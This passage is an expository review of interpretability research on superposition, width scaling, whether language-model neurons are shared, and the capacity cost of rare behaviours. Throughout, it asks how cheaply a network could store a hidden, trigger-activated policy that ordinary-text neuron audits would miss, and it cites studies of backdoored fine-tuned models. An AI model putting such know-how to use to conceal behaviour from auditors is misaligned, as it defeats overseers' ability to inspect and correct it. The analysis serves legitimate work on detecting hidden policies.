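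The proportionality to k is probably only approximate. In the quadratic toy model described earlier, the harm from each new feature grew with the number of other active features, so the total harm grew roughly as k². However, the tests by Liu, Liu and Gore covered fairly crowded layers. With 7.5 features active in 63 dimensions, there are 0.12 active features per dimension, compared with 0.008 when 100 are active in 12,288. In both models, the harm from a rare feature is proportional to p/d, but they assume that features become active independently, so they leave out the interference among features in a set that is always active together.

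Training doesn't spread the interference evenly either. In the strongly superposed networks, the features fell into two groups. The more common features had vectors longer than 1, with overlaps close to the minimum, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The first group contained about d²/2 features, or all of them if there were fewer than that, so in a layer of 39 dimensions it held about 760 of the 1,000. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that training squeezes the rare features into a narrow region, where they overlap heavily with each other but little with the common ones. They add that the real pattern is probably more gradual, with rarer features getting less room. If language models do the same, a rarely active set would mostly interfere with other rare features, which would support the view that adding one does almost no harm.

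This crowding among rare features can dominate the loss when frequencies fall steeply. Liu, Liu and Gore measured how the loss changes with width d when frequencies are proportional to 1/i^α. The loss fell as a power of 1/d, with an exponent close to 1 up to α = 1.5 and roughly 2(α − 1) above that. They found this rule by observation and have not fully derived it.

### From the toy model to real ones

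To test the prediction on language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature. In its last step, a language model scores every token by multiplying the final activation vector by an output matrix, which has one row per token. That row serves as the token's direction. Vocabularies have more than fifty thousand tokens, while the activation vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions.

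Liu, Liu and Gore examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of non-zero length, so they concluded that all the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/d, with considerable scatter. Token frequencies fell about as 1/i, a distribution for which the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1.

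Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error, but Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the prediction still holds. Cross-entropy measures how little probability the model gave to the correct next token. When the final vector points towards that token, each wrong token's score depends on its overlap with that direction. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and what remains of their sum depends on the language rather than on the width. The leading term that depends on width is then the sum of squared overlaps, which scales as 1/d.

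"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" (Liu et al., 2025) measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted it as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, where d is the model's width. The fit used a single α but allowed a different constant for each pairing of model family and text. It gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

This supports the view that features compete for space, because extra dimensions would not help a wider model if the narrower one already had enough. But wider models in these families usually also have more layers and parameters. The fit attributes the whole effect of model size to width, so the exponent alone can't show that width is the cause.

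### Separating width from depth

Liu, Liu and Gore recognised this problem. They expected depth to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, where developers seemed to be adding layers rather than dimensions. The same group tried to separate the effects of width and depth in two later papers. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted separate terms for width, depth and amount of data to about 200 measurements from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and training data. The width exponent was 0.98 and the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, so the width effect remains when depth has its own term.

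| Measurement | Source | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, three frequency distributions | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | 0.89 to 1.01 |
| Four families of language models | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla, with width inferred from parameter count | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, with separate terms for depth and data | Liu and colleagues | 0.98 ± 0.08 |

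Toy models don't always give an exponent so close to 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in a different toy model, where doubling the width would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.5.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines these results into a formula for loss with one term each for limited training, width and depth, and a constant for the unpredictability of language. The width term is assumed to be inversely proportional to width, and the depth term to the number of layers. If a model's width and depth are chosen to minimize loss for its parameter count, the width term is then twice the depth term. When the amount of training is also chosen to make the best use of computing power, the training, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Limited width would then account for a third of the loss that a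 bigger and longer-trained model could avoid. These ratios follow from the assumed exponents, so they are only as reliable as the formula.

For a rough estimate of how much a new feature raises a language model's loss, suppose that the average number of features active at once, k, is 100 and that limited width adds a full nat per token, a high figure for a large model. If this added loss is proportional to k, as in the toy model, a new feature active on one token in a million adds about a hundred-millionth of a nat. A million such features would add a hundredth of a nat, before counting any benefit they bring. The proportionality is the least certain assumption, because Liu, Liu and Gore varied k only in the toy model.

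### What tokens can't show

Tokens are a convenient substitute for features, but a poor one for studying rare features. The output matrix has a row for every token by design, and each row has a non-zero length even before training. So finding that every row is non-zero doesn't show that the model represents everything in its training data. A model might represent fifty thousand tokens in strong superposition while failing to represent millions of rarer concepts.

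That possibility matters because there is another explanation for why larger models do better. In what Liu and Gore describe as the mainstream view, features or skills have power-law frequencies, models learn the common ones first, and larger models learn more of the rarer ones. This resembles weak superposition, where width helps by making room for more features rather than by reducing overlap. Space is scarce on either account, but the mainstream view implies that a very rare feature is left out, rather than stored with a little added overlap.

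The output matrix also shows only how the last activation vector separates tokens. It provides little evidence about crowding in the middle layers, where a model would have to represent plans or intentions. Results for activation vectors may not extend to neurons at all, as Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*.

### Counting features in Claude 3 Sonnet

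Sparse autoencoders show those middle layers more directly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. A sparsity penalty reduced the number of directions each autoencoder used at once. Some directions had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience or errors in code.

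| Directions in dictionary | Share inactive on ten million tokens | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but it is surely far below a million. If even a modest share of these directions corresponds to features the model represents, the layer is in superposition. The number of remaining directions also kept growing with dictionary size, so there is no sign that the largest dictionary had captured all of the model's features.

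The dictionaries are least informative about rarely active features. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a feature for it, and they describe even the full set of features as incomplete. The test for inactive directions can also misclassify directions for rare features. A feature active on one token in a hundred million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten million tokens, so even a perfectly learned direction for it would probably count as dead.

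A concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% for rare features, noise or other structure. The counts can also be too high, because autoencoders sometimes split a single feature into several directions. Shi and colleagues warn in their survey that, on several common tests, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones.

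The number of directions active at once is a more useful measurement for judging the effect of adding a feature. In all three dictionaries it averaged fewer than 300 per token. In the earlier example of ten million random directions in 12,288 dimensions, raising k from 100 to 300 would increase the false alarms from 0.15 to about 7,000 per input, so it matters whether the true number is closer to 100 or 300. It could also be higher than 300, since the measured count depends partly on the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, and a weaker penalty would allow more active directions.

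### Common features first

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains why dictionaries of different sizes contain different features. It assumes that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at once. A dictionary too small for all of them should then recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should also recover rarer ones. The paper proves that a well-trained dictionary with m directions recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below m in frequency.

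This guarantee is weak when there are many rare features. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 131,072 directions will recover only a few hundred features, up to a constant factor. If they fall almost as slowly as token frequencies, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Autoencoders trained on simulated data recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

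Peng and colleagues tested the idea on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 90 million texts.

- About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary, and the more common features were more likely to persist.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero.
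- Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. One that responded to words beginning with "a" first split into features for "ab", "ap" and other pairs of letters, then reappeared beside them.

The stability across sizes and datasets makes it more plausible that dictionaries find features the model really has. It doesn't help decide whether the model stores rare features at almost no cost or at a considerable one. The rarest features come last because the *dictionary* has too few directions, and the order would be the same in either case. Embedding models also do a different job from language models that generate text, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

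Their theory implies that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained with too strong a sparsity penalty and so activated fewer directions than the model has active features. If that is right, the layer is more crowded than the figure of 300 suggests. This would favour the contested-space reading, though the extra crowding is inferred from theory and has not been counted.

### Near-minimal overlap without training

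The tokens in the output matrices have a squared overlap of about 1/d, which is close to the minimum. Borobia and colleagues showed that random directions come almost exactly as close, so an untrained output matrix would give much the same figure. The tokens do overlap, since there are more of them than dimensions, but this measurement can't show whether training found a good arrangement.

Borobia and colleagues do find evidence of training in how unevenly directions share the space. They give each direction a score between 0 and 1, called its leverage. The scores add up to d, much as feature capacities do in a full layer, and interference under the best linear readout is lowest exactly when all the scores are equal. In the released sets of directions they examined, the scores varied by 9% to 47% of their average, compared with 0.5% to 2% for random directions. This unevenness accounts for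 all the excess interference described earlier.

The excess depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 20% at layer 17 but only 2% at the deepest layer sampled, so a measurement at the output may poorly predict the excess in the middle of a network. In Pythia-160m, dictionaries 5, 43 and 85 times the layer's width all had an excess of about 7%, although the variation in their scores rose from 28% to 47% of the average. The excess depends mainly on the lowest scores, so extra spread among the higher ones barely affects it.

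The contested-space reading would predict unequal shares, because training should give more room to features whose capacity is worth more. The evidence for this is mild, however, because Borobia and colleagues didn't test whether the directions with the most room matter most to the loss. Directions that never become active also affect the scores, although they make no difference to the model.

### Directions with more than one effect

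All these calculations treat a feature as a direction, and the length of a vector in that direction as the feature's strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested that assumption by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. If features are directions, a longer vector should produce more of the same effect, and the sum of two vectors should produce both effects.

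Hewitt found exceptions to both rules. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four lengths. One of these tasks was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task when added alone, but produced a third, unrelated task when added together.

If one direction can have four effects, counting directions could underestimate how much a layer stores, and a new feature might not need its own direction. That would support the nearly-free reading. The experiment with two vectors points against that reading, because combining them produced a different behaviour instead of a slight error in each feature. Interference of that kind could do far more harm than a squared overlap suggests.

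But Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones with these properties. The experiments show how a model can respond to an added vector, but not that its own activations use the same arrangement on ordinary text. He anticipates the objection that such vectors are unnatural and replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural one. He also accepts that linear probes and additive steering often work well, and that some directions may be truly linear.

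Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a related mismatch between steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features. Shukla decomposed Gemma-2-2B-IT steering vectors for 950 concepts into autoencoder features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top twenty. It was at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Either the steering vectors work in some other way, or the autoencoder's features aren't the directions the model uses for those concepts. If the features are wrong, autoencoder counts of stored and active features would be an unreliable basis for estimating how much one more feature would hurt the model's performance. The link between width and loss doesn't depend on autoencoders, so it is firmer evidence that space in language models is limited.

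## The dispute over whether language-model neurons are shared

The link between width and loss concerns the residual stream. It might not apply to a transformer's neurons, since each MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A hidden policy would need neurons of its own if every neuron served a single function, but it could share existing ones if neurons routinely served several unrelated functions. For years most interpretability researchers assumed that neurons were shared, but in the autumn of 2026 several of them argued that this assumption was wrong.

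### The car neuron, revisited

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the early image classifier that had convinced much of the field of superposition. Cammarata helped find the original evidence and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

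The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the proposed structure.

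InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

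This conflicts with the toy models less than it might seem. Elhage and colleagues' networks also merged features when space was very limited, provided the features were correlated. Kinds of car are very strongly correlated, whereas most toy models use independent features, so their networks have no good candidates to merge. Natural images may contain so many related concepts that a network rarely has to combine unrelated ones. But researchers judge a neuron interpretable by inspecting it, and they could easily miss a second feature that it responds to in only one of a million images.

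### One main job per pole

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in current models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.) Another 7% or so had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The GPT-2 labelling project mentioned at the start, which Cammarata began, produced good descriptions for fewer than 2% of neurons. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

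He thinks most of the remaining mess comes from neurons developing in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call its inputs unrelated.

The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting by poles also hides one kind of sharing. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles, even though it uses its sign to store two features in one number, as in the smallest example of superposition. The audit is therefore compatible with two unrelated features per neuron,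 though hardly with dozens of prominent ones.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports mixed reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that neurons are shared, because a model with one job per neuron could still be far too large for anyone to understand.

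### Removing the weak activations

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author, but the measurements are on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses blocks of neurons (experts) for each token, and the chosen blocks contain 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 of these with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

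They call this effect modest, which is debatable. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built approximations of a much smaller language model, which had a loss of 2.71 nats, and found the point in training at which the original had performed equally badly. An approximation with a loss 0.4% higher matched the original after 82% of its training compute, and one with a loss 4.8% higher matched it after only 27%. In that model, a rise of 2.9% would undo a substantial part of training.

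The rise in loss is also large compared with what a rare feature contributes. If the loss is 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. Removing 58,000 features would have the same effect if each appeared once in a million tokens and reduced the loss by one nat when it did. Pruning would preserve a rare feature that strongly activates a few neurons, but it would remove one that weakly activates many, and the average loss would barely change.

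Tigges and colleagues also traced what makes each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the firings into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model was 95% accurate at using a description to distinguish random text from passages where the neuron fires. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could at best undo.

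These results are good evidence about common functions but weaker evidence about rare ones, because a description that omits a neuron's rarest function would pass nearly every test. The study includes an example, a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The two words share an ending, so the neuron may have extended from one to the other, like the "diy" neuron. Either way, the neuron has a rarely active function in addition to its main one.

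The choice of text also affects what an audit finds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and proposes trying stranger ones, such as jailbreaks, gibberish, glitch tokens and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A hidden policy would be inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so an audit based on ordinary text would miss any neuron's role in it.

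Researchers outside Goodfire had already reached a similar view of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to make verbs agree with their subjects almost perfectly, and that removing those neurons almost abolished the behaviour. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look a hundred times less efficient than sparse autoencoder features because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations and a better method of assigning credit, neurons did about as well as the features. But this result doesn't show what else those 200 neurons do.

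### What a neuron adds when it fires

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If two unrelated features shared the neuron, that vector would normally contain something of both, so using the neuron for one feature would also add some of the other. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

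Judging a neuron only by the inputs that activate it can be misleading. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John". This kind of sharing causes no interference because both facts require the same output.

This is the strongest evidence in the dispute against heavily shared neurons, because it concerns the interference itself rather than a label. But like the other studies, it could miss a feature spread over several hundred neurons, because the method looks for recognisable concepts and such a feature would contribute very little to each neuron's vector.

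### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons kept still rose.

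| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Much of the twentyfold increase in neurons kept comes from the larger model having more layers. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number kept per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The residual stream becomes 8.4 times as wide, so if the number of neurons kept roughly indicates the number of active features, the larger model is slightly less crowded per dimension. The test is also a little stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is fewer nats.

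A more awkward result for Goodfire is that if a model has to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A neuron devoted to the Titanic could not be needed that often. Either many neurons have very broad functions, or their moderate activations do something that a description of their strongest activations leaves out.

inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues' 7.8% is partly a matter of what they counted. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method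 made the neurons look almost as selective. Whether this applies to Goodfire's model is unknown, since its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

None of this directly tests whether unrelated features share a neuron, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each neuron represented only one feature.

### Compression in the residual stream only

Linsefors takes a position between the two sides. She expects a typical transformer to compress features in the residual stream, using nearly orthogonal directions, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained networks at or close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. She gives four reasons:

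- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Compensating with error correction is probably not worth it.
- A recent method for taking a model apart found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Arithmetic supports the claim that the residual stream has the greater need for superposition. In a model with 32 layers, a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 16,384 neurons per layer, about 524,000 neurons add their vectors to the same 4,096 dimensions, or 128 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had only one function, their outputs would have to overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found harmful connections caused by this overlap in a trained transformer, although it still describes the neurons as polysemantic.

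The argument from noise fits the theory of computing with shared neurons, in which one construction used half of its layers to correct errors. Evidence from toy models that training finds such solutions has also weakened. One small network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs. Without that mixing, the advantage disappeared.

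Linsefors's doubt about error correction is harder to assess. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that language models tolerate small perturbations to their residual-stream activations. Theory predicts that a network computing in superposition should protect the directions of its features more than arbitrary ones, and the paper reports evidence of that pattern. If it is right, models already devote some resources to error correction. But they may need it only to clean up interference in the residual stream, which Linsefors accepts.

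Bushnaq, Linsefors and colleagues counted the working parts of a four-layer language model. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces each token needs. Of the 38,912 pieces available, only 9,972 remained in use, including those in the attention layers. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so if each piece is one mechanism, there are more neurons than mechanisms and the mechanisms don't need to share neurons.

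The count is probably too low, for three reasons that all bear on rare features. A piece counts as alive only if its average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above one in a million, so a mechanism that matters on only one token in two million would count as dead. The pieces also don't fully reproduce the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues used only the pieces predicted to matter on each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Finally, the method can merge separate mechanisms. Some pieces seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, much like a neuron whose positive and negative activations serve different functions.

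The evidence favours Linsefors's division for features common enough to study. The residual stream has to be in superposition, and most neurons seem to serve one purpose in most of their strong firings. For features active on fewer than one token in a million, nobody has looked closely enough to know whether the division holds.

### How facts can outnumber neurons

A fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. This answers one objection to unshared neurons, which is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron, for example, helps with both the Gospel and the password cracker, and other neurons must supply the context that tells them apart. Likewise, Arora and colleagues found small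 sets of neurons that identify a city's state as a step towards naming the state's capital. A model can use the step from state to capital for every city in the state.

Combinations are plentiful, since a layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 730 billion different sets of three. The weights needed to connect the right combination to the right answer limit the number of facts, because each weight holds only a few bits.

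Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a feature. If "John wrote the fourth Gospel" is a feature, then a layer is in superposition by definition when a decoder can recover more such facts from it than it has neurons. If only the underlying concepts are features, the same layer, with the same neurons and the same interference, may have no superposition.

### Lost detail instead of noise

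If unrelated features do share neurons freely, the earlier estimates hold, and a new feature adds a little noise in proportion to how often it is active. If neurons represent Cammarata's coarser concepts instead, features still compete for space, but the network loses some other distinction when a new feature takes over a neuron. For example, it might end up representing two kinds of car with one neuron.

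Noise from a rarely active set of features mostly affects the rare inputs on which the set is active, but lost detail affects ordinary inputs whenever the missing distinction would have helped, even if the new feature is never active. The size of that loss depends on the least valuable distinction the network was still making, and the new feature's rarity doesn't reduce it.

A rough calculation shows how much one neuron might be worth. A model with a 12,288-dimensional residual stream, 96 layers and 49,152 neurons per layer has 4.7 million neurons. Suppose that its limited size costs it one nat per token, the same high figure as in the earlier estimate, and that this cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. One neuron is then worth about 0.0000002 nats per token. That is about twenty times the estimated noise from a feature active on one token in a million, and two thousand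 times the noise from a feature a hundred times rarer. A policy with a thousand neurons of its own would raise the loss by about 0.0002 nats. (In practice the least useful neurons would go first, so the true figure could be well below this.)

Rarity would then help determine whether training keeps a feature at all. A feature that saves one nat whenever it is active would be worth a neuron only if it appears more than about once in five million tokens. With noise there was no such threshold, because harm and benefit shrank together as a feature became rarer. A hidden policy that never improves a training output would fall below any threshold, and training would gain more from reclaiming its neurons than from removing a source of rare noise.

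In Linsefors's view, a new feature's direction in the residual stream uses almost none of the model's capacity, but the neurons that compute the feature use much more. The earlier estimate of 8 to 57 parameters for a new AND assumed that features share neurons about as efficiently as theory allows. Without sharing, a new AND takes closer to the 24,576 weights of a whole neuron. A thousand such neurons would still make up only one part in 40,000 of a trillion-parameter model.

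However, a new behaviour can build on existing neurons. A neuron can develop an offshoot, as the Colorado neuron may have done, and existing neurons can serve a new purpose in new combinations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. The fine-tuned models included some that researchers had deliberately given backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining. The more of these functions a hidden policy can reuse, the fewer distinctions the rest of the model loses to make room for it.

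## What it costs to add a rarely active behaviour to a network

The estimates so far of how much one more feature would harm a network are based on the features it already has. Researchers have also measured the harm more directly, by adding whole extra tasks or large sets of invented facts to a network and testing how much worse it became at everything else.

### Many models in one set of weights

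Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored dozens of models in a single network. Each task gets its own random list of +1s and −1s, with one entry for every input to a layer. The network multiplies the inputs by this list, flipping the sign of about half of them, and then applies the shared weights. Training with one list stores a task in the weights in scrambled form, and only the same list unscrambles it. With any other list, the task adds random noise that averages to zero.

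The main test used images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way, and the network learned 50 such tasks in turn. An ordinary network forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones, and ended with an average accuracy of 61.8% on the last ten, compared with 97.6% for a network that used the sign lists. When a network with the sign lists had 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, its accuracy on the first task barely changed while it learned the other 49.

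A feature interferes only with inputs in which it is present, but a stored model adds noise to every input because its weights are always part of the sum. Using the model less often therefore doesn't reduce the noise. Cheung and colleagues estimate that the variance of this noise, relative to the signal, grows in proportion to the number of other stored models divided by the layer's width, provided that a neuron's weights line up well with its inputs. A wider layer therefore reduces the noise, and at a width of 12,288, one extra model of equal size would add noise with a variance of only about 0.01% of the signal's.

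The noise adds up. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) retested the method's most accurate version, which uses random rotations instead of sign flips, on up to 250 shuffled-digit tasks. They compared it with separate networks and with their own method.

| Tasks learned | Shared weights | One mask per task | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
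| 50 | 94.7% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 87.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| 250 | 61.1% | 95.7% | 96.6% |

Wortsman and colleagues' method keeps a network's weights fixed at random values and learns a mask for each task, which specifies the connections to keep and the ones to switch off. Learning a new mask can't damage an old one. A smaller network learned 2,500 tasks this way with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for separate networks. The gap was about as wide after ten tasks, so it comes from using random weights, and adding tasks barely reduces accuracy.

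Each added task instead takes up storage. A mask takes one bit per connection, so 2,500 masks take 2,500 bits per connection before compression. A trained parameter holds perhaps 2 to 4 bits, so the masks have to be stored outside the network. For 100 tasks made from ImageNet photographs, the masks took up 66 to 195 megabytes, or about 0.7 to 2 megabytes per task, and the most accurate set scored 89.6%. Separate networks scored 92.6% but took up about 102 megabytes each. Wortsman and colleagues also stored masks inside a second network of fixed size, but tested this on only five tasks.

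A later paper, *ImpressLearn* (2022), argues that separate masks need extra memory for every task and prevent one task from benefiting from another. It instead handles new tasks using a fixed set of earlier masks. The second objection is a little too strong, because Wortsman and colleagues had already started each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. On 20 small image tasks, this raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, matching separate networks. Both results suggest that a network can add a task more efficiently if it reuses what it already has.

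### Junk that slows learning

The contested-space reading seems to be best supported by experiments on language models trained on invented biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of biographical fact a model could store. It stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

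They then added junk biographies of other invented people, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. They trained the model for longer, so that each useful fact still appeared as often as before. The table compares the useful knowledge this model stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures to each fact without junk.

| Junk | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
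|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | About 1/2 |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | About the same |
| 1,000 people | 100 | About the same |

The varied junk caused the twentyfold loss by slowing the model's learning of useful facts, not by filling its memory. Each of the 100 million people in that junk appeared only about once or less in typical runs, so the model learned almost nothing about them, and longer training recovered much of the loss. The 1,000 repeated people did no harm, even though they appeared often enough for the model to learn them. Besides the names, their biographies contain only about 48,000 bits, which would fit in 24,000 parameters.

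In the marked text, every useful biography began with a special token, much like a website's name at the top of a page. The model learned from the data which source was useful, without being told, and the twentyfold loss shrank to a twofold one. Like Cheung and colleagues' sign lists, the token gives the network a reliable cue that separates one kind of input from another. A hidden policy's trigger could do the same.

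The experiment is otherwise a poor model of a rare behaviour, because the harmful junk made up most of the training text. A behaviour that appears on one token in a million would hardly slow anything else down.

### A threshold for rare knowledge

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that a model may learn almost nothing from a rare dataset. A model with 70 million parameters learned practically none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text. Its accuracy rose steadily as their share increased above 30%. With a 410-million-parameter model and four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

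More training didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still answered almost no questions correctly. The same abrupt change appeared when the rare material was a skill (calculating the slope between two points) instead of a set of facts.

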